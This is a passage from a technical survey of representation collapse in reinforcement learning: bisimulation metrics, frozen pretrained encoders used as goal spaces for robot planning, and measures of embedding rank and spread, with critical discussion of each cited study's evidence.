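They add an intrinsic reward to prevent collapse. The agent earns it when its dynamics model predicts the next embedding badly. In the simpler tasks they cap this reward at 0.1, which is enough to allow a diameter of 10 when the environment's own reward is constant. The intrinsic reward should fade as the model improves, but it also disappears if the encoder collapses first, because a constant embedding is perfectly predictable. They also add an inverse dynamics loss, which doesn't depend on reward.

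They tested these changes on a version of Cartpole that rewards the agent only while the pole is within 0.12° of vertical, instead of the usual 12°. They also added random numbers to the observations, up to three times as many as the state contains. DBC's embeddings exploded and the agent failed, even without the added noise. With limited embedding lengths, DBC did as well as plain SAC, which uses no bisimulation metric. SAC failed once the observations contained noise, while DBC with both the length limit and intrinsic reward solved the task. At the highest noise level, only the versions with both succeeded.

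On mountain car, every method without intrinsic reward failed, including SAC. DBC with intrinsic reward but no length limit also failed. Adding inverse dynamics to the intrinsic reward and length limit made learning faster and more stable. SAC failed even though it has no metric that could collapse, so the intrinsic reward may have helped mainly by making the agent explore. The Cartpole result is good evidence that embeddings explode in practice, but the evidence that preventing collapse caused the gains on mountain car is weaker.

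The full method also outperformed DBC on two simulated robot tasks that used camera images, both with and without background videos. When one of these tasks had both a sparse reward and background videos, DBC made no progress.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that DBC became much more stable on the sparse Cartpole task when they weighted both terms of the metric by 0.5, instead of weighting the reward difference by 1 and the Wasserstein term by γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, this change lowers the largest possible distance from 100 to 1. But it would make the metric less useful for distant goals. In the corridor, with a policy that steps right, position 9 would be 0.5 from the goal, position 5 would be 0.97 and position 0 would be 0.999, so the agent's progress over the first half of the corridor would barely change the distance.

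### Replacing the reward with a noisy prediction

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the reward difference with

E|r̂_i − r̂_j|,

where r̂_i and r̂_j are random draws from a reward predictor. For each state and action, the predictor outputs a Gaussian with a mean and a standard deviation σ. Their method, TEB, uses the resulting metric to train the encoder and to compute an exploration bonus.

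Their theorem covers states where the true reward is 0. It assumes that the predicted reward equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise with a positive variance. If the noise has mean 0 and is independent between states, the difference between two predictions has a standard deviation of √2·σ and an average size of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With a weight of 1 on the reward term and γ on the Wasserstein term, the proof gives

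1.13σ ≤ average distance ≤ 1.13σ/(1 − γ).

This quantity appears in the theorem as the expected diameter, but its definition in the proof is the average distance between pairs. Because this average is positive, a constant encoder no longer has zero loss.

The guarantee can be very weak. In the robot experiments, γ is 0.97 and σ can fall to 0.0001, at which point the average distance could be as small as 0.0001 and would be at most 0.004. A predictor trained only on rewards of 0 should become certain of them, which drives σ towards this minimum. All states would then pass a threshold of 0.5.

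The noise also adds about the same amount to every pair of states, so it can keep embeddings apart without making their distances informative. Even two draws for the same state and action differ by 1.13σ on average. Liang and colleagues speculate that the predictor may also generalise from the first few rewards to similar states, which would add useful differences.

They tested TEB on six simulated robot tasks with camera images and sparse rewards. The table shows the best success rates during training, averaged over three runs. RAP is an earlier bisimulation method, and ICM rewards the agent for transitions that its model predicts badly.

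| Success rate (%) | TEB | RAP | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-out-of-hole | 93.1 | 50.2 | 76.1 |
| Pick-place | 98.2 | 77.6 | 95.5 |
| Push-back | 98.4 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Box-close | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Stick-pull | 87.8 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Coffee-push | 91.7 | 79.1 | 87.0 |

Part of TEB's lead comes from its exploration bonus. In a separate comparison without the bonus, predicted rewards still worked better than true rewards on most of the three tasks. The noise in the predictions may explain this, but so may the way TEB trains its predictor on the discounted sum of the next few rewards, which spreads a rare reward to the states before it. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

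*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also averages the difference over pairs of actions, but with the true rewards. This fixes a different flaw, which is that the usual reward term compares only average rewards. Suppose every action in one state earns 0.5, while in another state half of the actions earn 0 and half earn 1. The usual term is 0 because the averages are equal, but the average difference between pairs of actions is 0.5. But if the reward is constant, both versions give 0.

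A metric can avoid this problem by not using reward. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) builds a bisimulation-style distance from what the agent can control, which can differ between states even when all rewards are the same.

### JEPA-Bisim: bisimulation without a reward

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, drop the reward term without replacing it. They start from DINO-WM, whose frozen image encoder is DINOv2, and add a small trainable encoder that compresses each image patch from 384 numbers to 32. Planning then minimises the squared latent distance to the goal in the smaller space. The small encoder and the predictor T train together on a self-prediction loss and on

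(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²,

where w and w′ are the compressed embeddings of two stored states, and a and a′ are the actions that followed them.

Without the reward term, the diameter bound becomes D ≤ γD, so D must be 0. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that mapping all states to one point minimises this loss. The same mapping also minimises the self-prediction loss, and the frozen features don't prevent this, because the small encoder can still discard everything in them.

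A variance penalty protects the embedding instead. Training begins with VICReg's penalties and later switches to a version based on principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The new version requires a minimum variance along every component except the first, because the first component of DINOv2's features mostly captured the background. It also includes a covariance penalty, but if the components come from the current batch, as in the published formula, their covariances are always zero, so only the minimum variance requirement protects the embedding.

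The bisimulation loss barely penalizes slow-feature collapse either. In the example with red and blue walls, the two embeddings are 2 apart before and after every step, so with γ = 0.99 the target is 1.98 and the squared error is 0.0004. The experiments don't test this case, because the backgrounds changed only after training.

In PointMaze with the usual background, JEPA-Bisim reached 78% of its goals and DINO-WM 80%. Across five changes to the background or added moving dots, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 21.5% of its original value, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%. Training DINO-WM with varied backgrounds reduced this drop to 7.8%. On Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim was worse with the usual background (36% against 48%) but better on average after the changes (about 33% against 25%). These comparisons change the loss function, variance penalty and embedding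 size together, so they don't show which of the three made planning more robust.

Toso and colleagues justify dropping the reward by citing a separate run that included a reward predictor. The predictor's loss fell almost to zero early in training, and they conclude that reward would have added little. But the loss would also be close to zero if the reward hardly varied in the data, and in that case restoring the reward term would not have prevented collapse.

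The pretrained features appear to matter more for robustness than the bisimulation loss. When Toso and colleagues trained the image encoder from scratch with the same method, success in PointMaze was 68% before the visual changes and fell by an average of 29.4% after them, a larger drop than DINO-WM's.

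## Frozen pretrained encoders as goal spaces

In the corridor with slips, self-prediction shrinks the embedding because a smaller c lowers the loss. Freezing the encoder's weights makes c a constant, so only the predictor can improve. No prediction loss, reward or policy gradient can change φ(s) or φ(g), so control training can't cause collapse, and a success threshold has to be set only once. The encoder usually comes from a model that others pretrained on large collections of photos or videos.

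A predictor trained on frozen embeddings has no trivial solution either, since its targets differ from state to state. *From Observations to States* (2026), which uses a frozen encoder to forecast time series, proves that a constant prediction can minimize a cosine loss only if the encoder already maps almost every input to the same direction.

But freezing also preserves the encoder's faults. If the encoder gives a cube inside a drawer the same embedding as a cube beside the drawer, the goal distance is the same for both, and training the policy or predictor can't change that. The embedding may also contain the cube's position but give it very little weight, as in the arm-and-object example.

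### R3M and VIP

An encoder can provide good inputs for a policy without providing a good reward, as two encoders from 2022 show. In *R3M*, Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained an image encoder on Ego4D, more than 3,500 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks. A contrastive loss makes the embeddings of frames that are close in time more similar than those of distant frames or frames from different videos. Another loss ties the embeddings to text descriptions of the videos, and a small penalty discourages large embeddings.

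"R3M: A Universal Visual Representation for Robot Manipulation" froze a pretrained encoder and trained policies on top of it to imitate demonstrations. In a real apartment, with 20 demonstrations per task, a robot arm succeeded in 56% of attempts with this encoder and 24% with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. The paper didn't test distance to a goal embedding as a reward and left that to future work.

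Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, addressed it with VIP. They used the same network architecture and video collection as R3M but trained the negative latent distance to act as a value function, with a cost of 1 for every step before the goal. Their derivation leads to the loss

L = (1 − γ)·E‖φ(o₀) − φ(g)‖ + log E exp(1 + γ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖).

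Here o₀ and g are the first and last frames of a clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames within it. The published formula reverses the signs of the last two distances, which would make a constant encoder the best solution. The loss doesn't involve actions, so the encoder can be trained on videos of people.

A constant encoder has a loss of 1. In the corridor, stretching the embedding to c = 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.91 for a clip that runs from position 0 to 10 with γ = 0.99. The per-step penalty therefore discourages collapse during pretraining, as it does in HILP.

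Ma and colleagues froze the VIP encoder and used the decrease in latent distance to the goal at each step as the reward for 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each viewed from three camera angles. A trajectory optimiser tested action sequences in the simulator itself, so prediction errors could not affect the results. With VIP's reward, about 30% of runs succeeded, rising to 44% when the optimiser tried more sequences. With R3M and an encoder trained to classify photos, more search often made the results worse. Extra search would make no difference if the reward had collapsed, but these rewards did vary, and Ma and colleagues attribute the worse results to reward hacking.

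A policy that learned by trial and error from VIP's reward succeeded in 40% of runs. It solved no tasks when it received VIP's embeddings as input but a sparse reward for true success.

On a real robot, they compared plain imitation of about 20 demonstrations with a version that gives more weight to steps with a high latent reward:

| Success in 10 attempts (%) | VIP, imitation | VIP, reward-weighted | R3M, imitation | R3M, reward-weighted |
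|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Push bottle | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Place melon | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 20 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

R3M's distances helped with the two pushing tasks. VIP failed every attempt when trained from scratch on only the demonstrations, which suggests that its objective needs the large video collection.

### Planning towards goal images

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a frozen encoder for planning. The encoder, DINOv2, was pretrained on photos. It divides an image into patches and outputs an embedding for each one. A transformer trained on recorded actions predicts the next set of patch embeddings. The planner then minimises the squared distance between the predicted embeddings and those of the goal image.

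The experiments also included encoders that summarise the whole image in one vector, and world models that learn their own encoders. All the models were trained without rewards.

| Success (%) | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, own encoder | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| TD-MPC2, own encoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3M, one vector | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| DINO, one vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
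| DINOv2 patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the missing reward signal. Its encoder may have collapsed without that signal, but they report no measurement that would show whether it did. They suggest that the single-vector encoders lose spatial detail that the patch features keep. LeWorldModel, which trains its own encoder, later did better than DINO-WM on Push-T.

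*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the approach to real robots. Its planning model, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds a predictor of about 300 million parameters to a frozen video encoder. The predictor was trained on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. The encoder was fixed before this training began, so it couldn't collapse onto the background as Zhang and colleagues' SIGReg models did.

The planner minimises the sum of absolute differences between predicted and goal features, executes one action and plans again. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the robot always reached a goal position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, an imitation policy.

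For pick-and-place, the robot received two extra goal images, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The arm's pose in each image indicates the next stage of the task, so a planner that mostly matches the arm's pose can still complete much of the task. This makes the results weaker evidence that the distance tracks the object.

### Testing the distance without a predictor

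A planner can fail because of errors in its predictions or in its distances. In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed prediction error by executing the candidate actions in a simulator and embedding the resulting images. They tried 300 action sequences from each of 360 states in reaching, picking and placing tasks, and compared every outcome with the goal image.

The latent distances computed from predicted and simulated images agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But the distances' correlation with true task progress was only 0.01 for predicted images and 0.03 for simulated ones, so a perfect predictor would hardly have helped.

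They then divided the squared feature distance among the image regions. Background patches accounted for 64.1%, robot patches for 33.1% and object patches for 2.8%. If the object patches matched the goal perfectly, the total distance would fall by 2.8%, and a 3% increase in the distance from the other patches would cancel that reduction.

A region matters to a planner only if its contribution changes between candidates. For the contribution S_r of region r and the total distance T, Liu and Ding measured this as

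Cov(S_r, T) / Var(T).

The object's share was 0.31%. This slightly oversimplifies the encoder, because its attention layers let the object influence background patches too.

The placement states in this experiment were a poor test because the robot was touching the object in only one of 60, and the true distances to the goal typically differed by less than 7 mm across all 300 candidates. A separate benchmark of 21 kitchen tasks avoids this problem by starting with the object in the gripper. Across six frozen encoders, whole-image distance had a rank correlation of at most 0.11 with the object's true distance to its goal. The distance between the centres of the object's outlines in the two images had a correlation of 0.87.

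Liu and Ding also planned with each distance, still using simulated outcomes. A task counted as solved if the object ended within 15 cm of its goal. The robot was visible in only one of the two sets of images. The feature-based rows use the DINOv3 encoder.

| Planning cost | Rank correlation, no arm | Tasks solved, no arm | Tasks solved, arm visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 0.05 | 8 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
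| Average over object patches | 0.35 | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Centre of object outline | 0.87 | 9 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Learned position, frozen encoder | 0.88 | 14 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| DOCK, adapted encoder | 0.92 | 15 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| True object distance | 1.00 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

Averaging over the object's patches removes the background from the cost, but the resulting vector encodes appearance as well as location. Using the centre of the object's outline instead ranks the candidates much better, but without the arm it solves no more tasks than averaging does, possibly because it doesn't include depth. V-JEPA 2-AC, planning with its own predictor and a single goal image, solved one task without the arm and none with it.

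DOCK learns to convert the averaged object features z into a position. While a robot holds an object, the object moves with the gripper, so the joint angles reveal its displacement d_ij between frames i and j. A small network f trains to make

f(z_j) − f(z_i) = d_ij / 0.1 m.

A constant output would predict no movement for any pair, so the measured displacements prevent collapse. They also fix the scale, so the goal distance is in metres.

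DOCK had some advantages in this comparison. Liu and Ding trained it in the same 21 scenes and used the benchmark's candidate and goal positions to decide where to collect data. Both training and testing relied on object outlines from the simulator, and a real camera can't make the arm invisible. In new kitchens with new kinds of objects, DOCK still solved six of nine tasks without the arm, against three for the best frozen feature distance. With the arm visible, DOCK solved at most three tasks and the frozen feature distances at most two.

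*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) found the same imbalance in DINOv2. Image patches showing the robot filled about half the image but contributed 72 to 79% of the squared distance, even though a linear readout of the features could locate the object. Planning with this distance solved none of six object tasks. A learned score on the same features raised average success to 68%. This score measured the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards.

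DINO-WM's success on Push-T is consistent with these failures. Push-T images show a large block on a plain background with no robot arm, so the block probably accounts for much more of the distance.

### Changes in appearance

Frozen features can help when a scene looks different from the training data. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object in each of five simulated houses. They then changed the surfaces, lighting, sky, clutter and objects' appearance, but kept the floor plan and all object positions the same.

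| Agent and encoder | Success in original house (%) | Success after all changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, own encoder | 93 | 29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 92 | 26 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 90 | 39 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 92 | 66 |
| TD-MPC2, own encoder | 99 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 99 | 80 |

PPO is a standard policy gradient algorithm, and MAE and I-JEPA are other pretrained image encoders. DINOv2 helped both kinds of agent, but MAE didn't help PPO, so freezing an encoder alone is not enough. New wall, floor and ceiling materials reduced success the most, lowering the average across all the agents tested from 94% to 66% on their own. The two versions of TD-MPC2 also differ in image resolution and in how many frames they receive, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap between them.

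All these agents learned from a reward for approaching and finding the object, so their policies could learn to ignore features that changed with the wallpaper. A fixed latent distance instead gives those features the same weight in every task.

The choice of encoder and camera also matters for planning. In *DUET-DINO*, Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026) predicted frozen DINOv3 features for two cameras, one beside a simulated robot and the other on its wrist. Their planner reached the target position in 92% of trials and completed a grasp-and-lift task in 60%. Predictions based on V-JEPA 2 underestimated how much the wrist camera's view would change. The planner scores a plan by dividing its latent distance by the distance predicted for doing nothing, so a value near 1 means the plan is hardly better than standing still.

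### Adapters and fine-tuning

Some remedies keep the encoder unchanged and change the target. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that a planner can stall even with exact predictions. In its example, the embeddings lie on the curve (s, s²), the goal is at s = 2, and a plan can increase s by at most 0.625. From s = −1.5, the squared distance to the goal is 15.3. The longest move leads to s = −0.875, where the squared distance is 18.7, so the planner never moves. Aiming for successive points on a recorded route avoids this, much as the extra goal images helped V-JEPA 2-AC.

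Another option is to train an adapter that converts the frozen embedding into a more useful one. But an adapter trained by self-prediction can collapse like any trainable encoder, so JEPA-Bisim needed a variance penalty even though its DINOv2 features were frozen.

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou et al., 2026) trains such an adapter to straighten an episode's path through latent space. It adds 1 − cos(v_t, v_{t+1}) to the prediction loss, where v_t is the change in the embedding from step t to t + 1. On a straight path, every step towards the goal reduces the latent distance, which would prevent the stall on the curve. Success improved by 20 to 30% with a gradient-descent planner that replanned as it went.

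The straightening term ignores the length of each change, so it doesn't stop the embedding from shrinking. Wang and colleagues use a stop-gradient to prevent that. They acknowledge that collapse remains possible in theory, but report that the stop-gradient was effective in their experiments.

An adapter can also learn from an outside signal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) trains one to rank states by their order in recorded trajectories, which improved planning in two navigation tasks while the encoder and world model stayed frozen. An adapter with constant output can't rank states, so this training signal should oppose collapse. DOCK's displacement loss, another outside signal, raised the number of solved tasks without the arm from 9 to 14 before any change to the encoder.

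Fine-tuning only the predictor is safe for the same reason as freezing the encoder, but it can't correct the distances. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) tried this on 21 tasks that a motionless robot fails, and in one comparison the number solved rose only from 13 to 15.

Fine-tuning the encoder removes the protection against collapse that freezing provides. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* notes that its training loss then has a trivial solution. The model learns to recover a target embedding from a noisy version, and if all targets are the same point, it can always output that point. The paper's remedy is to combine an EMA target with a variance penalty. Zhao and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 1 in robot models trained end to end without a safeguard. *WoMAP* (2025), a world model for finding objects, reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 made training unstable and harmed the model,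 while the loss fell steadily with a frozen encoder.

Liu and Ding compared fine-tuning losses. They trained a new position network in the same way on each version of DINOv3, then planned without the arm. The frozen encoder solved 10 of the 21 tasks. Fine-tuning on self-prediction with an EMA target reduced this to 7, fine-tuning on measured displacement raised it to 13, and using both losses raised it to 15. Self-prediction hadn't destroyed the embedding, since the new network's typical displacement error grew only from 24 to 25 mm. Each version had only one training run, but fine-tuning V-JEPA 2 on self-prediction alone caused the same drop, from 11 tasks to 8.

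## Measuring collapse

The training loss is a poor guide to collapse, because collapse can lower it. Researchers therefore also encode N stored observations as embeddings z₁ to z_N, each with d coordinates, and compute a number that describes how the embeddings are spread. Using the same observations throughout training is best, because otherwise the number can change when the agent starts visiting new places, even if its encoder stays the same.

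### Spread and direction

The variance of coordinate j is

Var_j = (1/N) Σᵢ (z_ij − z̄_j)².

In complete collapse, the variance is close to zero for every coordinate j. In the collapsed Cart Pole runs of *JEPA for RL*, the average over the coordinates fell below 10⁻⁷. A goal space can fail at much higher variance. The corridor embedding with c = 0.04 has a variance of 0.016, and all eleven positions pass the success threshold of 0.5. Variance also doesn't show whether all the coordinates are copies of one another.

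The mean pairwise distance is

(2 / N(N − 1)) Σ_{i<k} ‖zᵢ − z_k‖.

The mean distance between pairs of embeddings has the same units as the success threshold ε, which makes it easier to interpret. If the mean is a tenth of ε, at most 10% of pairs can be farther apart than ε, so at least 90% of randomly chosen state-goal pairs count as successes. But the mean can be large even when the embeddings vary along only one direction.

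The mean cosine similarity averages zᵢ·z_k / (‖zᵢ‖‖z_k‖) over the same pairs. It is 1 when all embeddings point the same way, and it separated the collapsed versions of SGI from the healthy ones. Because it ignores length, it doesn't change when the whole embedding shrinks. It can also be close to 1 when the embedding hasn't collapsed. If the encoder outputs (100, x) for position x in the corridor, the two ends have a cosine of 0.995 although they are 10 apart. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found cosines close to 1 between consecutive steps in Atari agents, and these did not indicate whether performance was getting worse.

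Some encoders rescale every embedding to length 1. The average length is then 1 even if all states have the same embedding, so it can't reveal collapse, as SCOUT's door experiment showed. The cosine between embeddings is a better check, because the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine. An average cosine of 0.99 means an average squared distance of only 0.02. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring also hides shrinkage, because every coordinate that varies at all then has a variance of 1.

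### Counting directions

The other common measures count how many directions the embeddings use. They start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the N × d matrix whose rows are the embeddings. If the embeddings have mean zero, σ_k²/N is the eigenvalue λ_k of the covariance matrix.

- **Numerical feature rank** is the number of k for which σ_k/√N is above a fixed cut-off, often 0.01.
- **Threshold rank** is the smallest k for which the first k directions hold 99% of the total. Work on value learning usually adds up the singular values and calls the result srank. Other work adds up their squares, which gives the share of the variance.
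- **Effective rank** is exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k is the share of direction k in the total. It equals m when m directions have equal shares and the rest have none.

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) computes the shares for effective rank from the singular values, as p_k = σ_k/Σσ plus a tiny constant for numerical stability. Zhao and colleagues use the eigenvalues instead.

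These choices matter. Suppose an embedding has mean zero and its covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Its singular values, divided by √N, are then 0.985, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Measure | Value | Value if the embedding shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Effective rank from singular values (RankMe) | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Directions that hold 99% of the variance | 3 | 3 |
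| Directions that hold 99% of the singular values (srank) | 4 | 4 |
| Singular values above 0.01 | 4 | 0 |

The threshold measure gives 3 because the first three eigenvalues add up to exactly 0.99, but it would give 4 if the rule required more than 99%. It counts a direction with 1% of the variance the same as the one with 97%. The effective rank of 1.18 is closer to what a latent goal depends on, since the first direction accounts for 97% of the average squared distance. Only the last measure changes when the embedding shrinks, because the others divide by the total variance.

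Subtracting the mean first can matter even more. For example, embeddings might have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, plus the same vector of length 100 added to every embedding. If the mean is not subtracted, one direction accounts for 10,001 of a total of 10,100, just over 99%, so the threshold rank is 1. But the added vector cancels in every distance between two states, so it does not harm the goal space. For latent goals, one should therefore subtract the mean.

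### Rank and accuracy in image models

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 image encoders, trained with five methods and evaluated on 11 datasets. For each method they varied settings such as loss weights and learning rate, and they computed the effective rank from 25,600 images. Encoders with a higher rank usually gave more accurate classification, even on datasets not used in training. The pattern also held for a classifier that assigns each image the label of its nearest neighbours. This classifier is closer to a latent goal because it uses distances.

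These results are correlations, because the settings that changed the rank also changed other things. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient. On a dataset of car photos, for instance, the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank. They advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

### Rank in value learning

*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) measured the numerical feature rank of Q-learning agents on Atari, using 5,000 states from each agent's stored experience and a cut-off of 0.01. The rank was higher in Pong, which gives frequent rewards, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Several agents' representations collapsed in games with rare rewards. The collapse was most severe in QR-DQN, which trains many outputs on the same features.

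A theorem for a simplified agent explains why. The agent has many linear value outputs with fixed random weights, and its features Φ learn by temporal-difference learning. If the policy never earns a reward, the features follow

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ,

where P is the transition matrix. All features then decay to zero. A feature with the same value in every state decays slowest, at a rate of 1 − γ, or 0.01 for γ = 0.99. In the two-state example where the agent switches state with probability 0.1, the difference between the states decays at 0.208, about 20 times as fast. The states therefore become indistinguishable well before the features vanish. The numerical rank tends to 0, but srank tends to 1, because it ignores scale.

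Lyle and colleagues also compared games in which Rainbow, a stronger Q-learning agent, does not reach superhuman scores. Agents with a low rank scored less than half the human average, while those with a high rank tended to score higher. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one run collapsed and learned the game only after its rank recovered. These results are correlational evidence that an agent needs a sufficient rank to perform well.

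Lyle and colleagues then tested InFeR, which adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to reproduce their initial values, multiplied by 100. This improved Rainbow's average performance over 57 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a simpler agent that had never scored began to earn rewards, even though its exploration method was no better. In a control experiment, they gave the last layer extra directions to use by appending the features of a fixed random network to the learned ones. Scores stayed about the same. InFeR's benefit therefore seems to come from its effect on how the whole network learns, not from the extra directions alone.

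DR3 shows that a high rank can accompany poor features. Kumar and colleagues trained agents on recorded play from 17 Atari games and penalised the inner product φ(s, a)ᵀφ(s′, a′) between the features of consecutive steps. With 5% of the recorded data, this raised the score of REM, an agent with many value outputs, from 25.9 to 60.2. Yet REM's srank was much higher without the penalty. Kumar and colleagues suspect that REM's many randomised targets keep the rank high without making the features useful. With DQN, by contrast, the rank fell during training on several games without the penalty and rose with it.

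DR3 acts on inner products, so it doesn't directly test the effect of rank. An earlier method penalised low srank directly and improved the median score of another agent, CQL, by 14.1%, compared with 31.5% for DR3. Raising the rank can therefore help, but it helped less than DR3 did.

### Rank in PPO

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They ran each setting five times and measured the policy network's threshold rank at 99% of the variance. The rank declined in five of the games and in seven of eight combinations of robot task and network type. More training passes over each batch of data made it decline sooner. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. At that point, most neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding, and the policy chose actions with nearly the same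 probabilities in every state.

PPO limits how far one update can change the policy in each state, which should prevent such a sudden failure. But when the embeddings of different states point the same way, an update for one state also changes the policy in the others, so the limit stops working. Moalla and colleagues saw this only near collapse. At higher ranks, they found no significant correlation between rank and how far updates exceeded the limit. For Atari, they consider single-digit ranks dangerous.

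Interventions by Moalla and colleagues support a causal role for the representation, though not for rank alone. Penalising changes in the inputs to the hidden neurons raised the rank and prevented performance collapse in two games. Changes to the optimiser also raised the rank but were not enough to prevent collapse. When the actor and critic shared an encoder, the rank settled at low but nontrivial values in games with frequent rewards, and the worst runs improved. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing the encoder made both rank and performance collapse. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when the researchers hid 90% of its rewards.

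*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther, et al., 2024), a survey of how networks lose the ability to learn new targets, classifies rank collapse as a resulting state of the network rather than a cause of plasticity loss. That fits these experiments, in which the successful remedies changed the training process and the rank changed with it.

### Rank in latent planners

All these agents learned from the environment's reward. In world models that plan by latent distance, higher rank has often accompanied worse planning. The comparison of LeWorldModel with Sub-JEPA is an example, but it shows only a correlation because the rank was an outcome of training. The same is true of the maze experiment by Touati and colleagues.

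Zhang and colleagues provide an intervention. On DROID, SIGReg raised the rank, but the plans became useful only after they also added inverse dynamics.

Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, explain how a perfect rank can still give the wrong distances. Suppose a linear encoder keeps the whole state and gives every latent direction the same variance s. The squared latent distance is then

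s·(x − x_g)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x_g),

where x and x_g are the current and goal states and Σ is the covariance of the states in the training data. If the arm's position has a variance of 4 in the data and the cube's has 0.04, a cube error counts 100 times as much as an equal arm error. With the variances reversed, the arm would dominate. The effective rank is 2 out of 2 in both cases.

The weighting matters when the planner can't reach the goal exactly and has to choose which error to leave. In a simulation with two state variables, Kang and colleagues reduced the noise in the environment 30-fold. Prediction error fell substantially, but the chosen actions remained about 0.16 worse than the best ones on a normalised scale.

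They then changed the spectrum with AnisoWM, which replaces SIGReg's round Gaussian with one whose variances can differ between coordinates, while keeping the sum of the variances fixed and the ratio of largest to smallest below a limit. The prediction loss and planner are the same as LeWorldModel's, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. Success rose in all four environments. Raising the limit further did not always help, so lower rank is not a reliable target either.

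### Tests closer to the goal

Rank and variance describe the pooled data, but an agent moves within one episode. Zhang and colleagues measure the within-episode share of the variance,

χ = E_b[tr Var(z | b)] / tr Var(z),

where b identifies the episode's background and tr adds up the variances of all coordinates. In the example with red and blue walls, χ is 0. In their trained models, 75% of the variance was between episodes on DROID and 28% on the cube task, where the scene barely changes.

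A very low χ is a warning sign of collapse, but maximizing χ is not a goal in itself. The DROID model that planned best had a χ of 0.12, while the plans from the two models with χ above 0.8 were no better than keeping the arm still. Episodes in which little happens also lower χ, so comparisons between encoders should use the same recordings.

A more direct test is whether states that are closer to the goal in the world are also closer in the latent space. Rank n states by latent distance and by true distance, and let δᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of state i. Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

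ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

ρ depends on which states are included. The curved corridor embedding, which satisfied both of VICReg's penalties, has ρ = 0.74 over all eleven positions. Over positions 0 to 5, ρ is −0.66, and an agent that starts at 0 gets stuck at 1. A good overall correlation can hide a region where reducing the distance moves the agent away from the goal.

The states that matter to a planner are the ones it chooses between. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) samples 64 action sequences from each of 200 starting states, executes all of them and compares their outcomes by latent and physical distance to the goal. Its world model ranked outcomes better by latent distance on every task, but this did not always improve the ranking by physical distance. If physical distance is measured only for the object, the test also detects an embedding dominated by the arm, as DOCK's near-zero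 correlations did.

Without a simulator to measure true distance, time can be used instead. Zhang and colleagues checked how steadily the latent distance to the final frame fell during expert demonstrations. The rank correlation between time and the decrease in distance was 0.48 to 0.75 across four environments, and 0.89 to 1.00 when distance was measured to nearby subgoals. A slow change in lighting could also produce a high correlation, and tasks that require the agent to move away from the goal first could lower it.

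For a threshold reward, the simplest test uses M states that are known not to be the goal and counts how many pass:

F = (1/M) Σ_m 1[‖φ(s_m) − φ(g)‖ < ε],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the corridor with the goal at 10, F is 0% for c = 1, 40% for c = 0.1 and 100% for c = 0.04.

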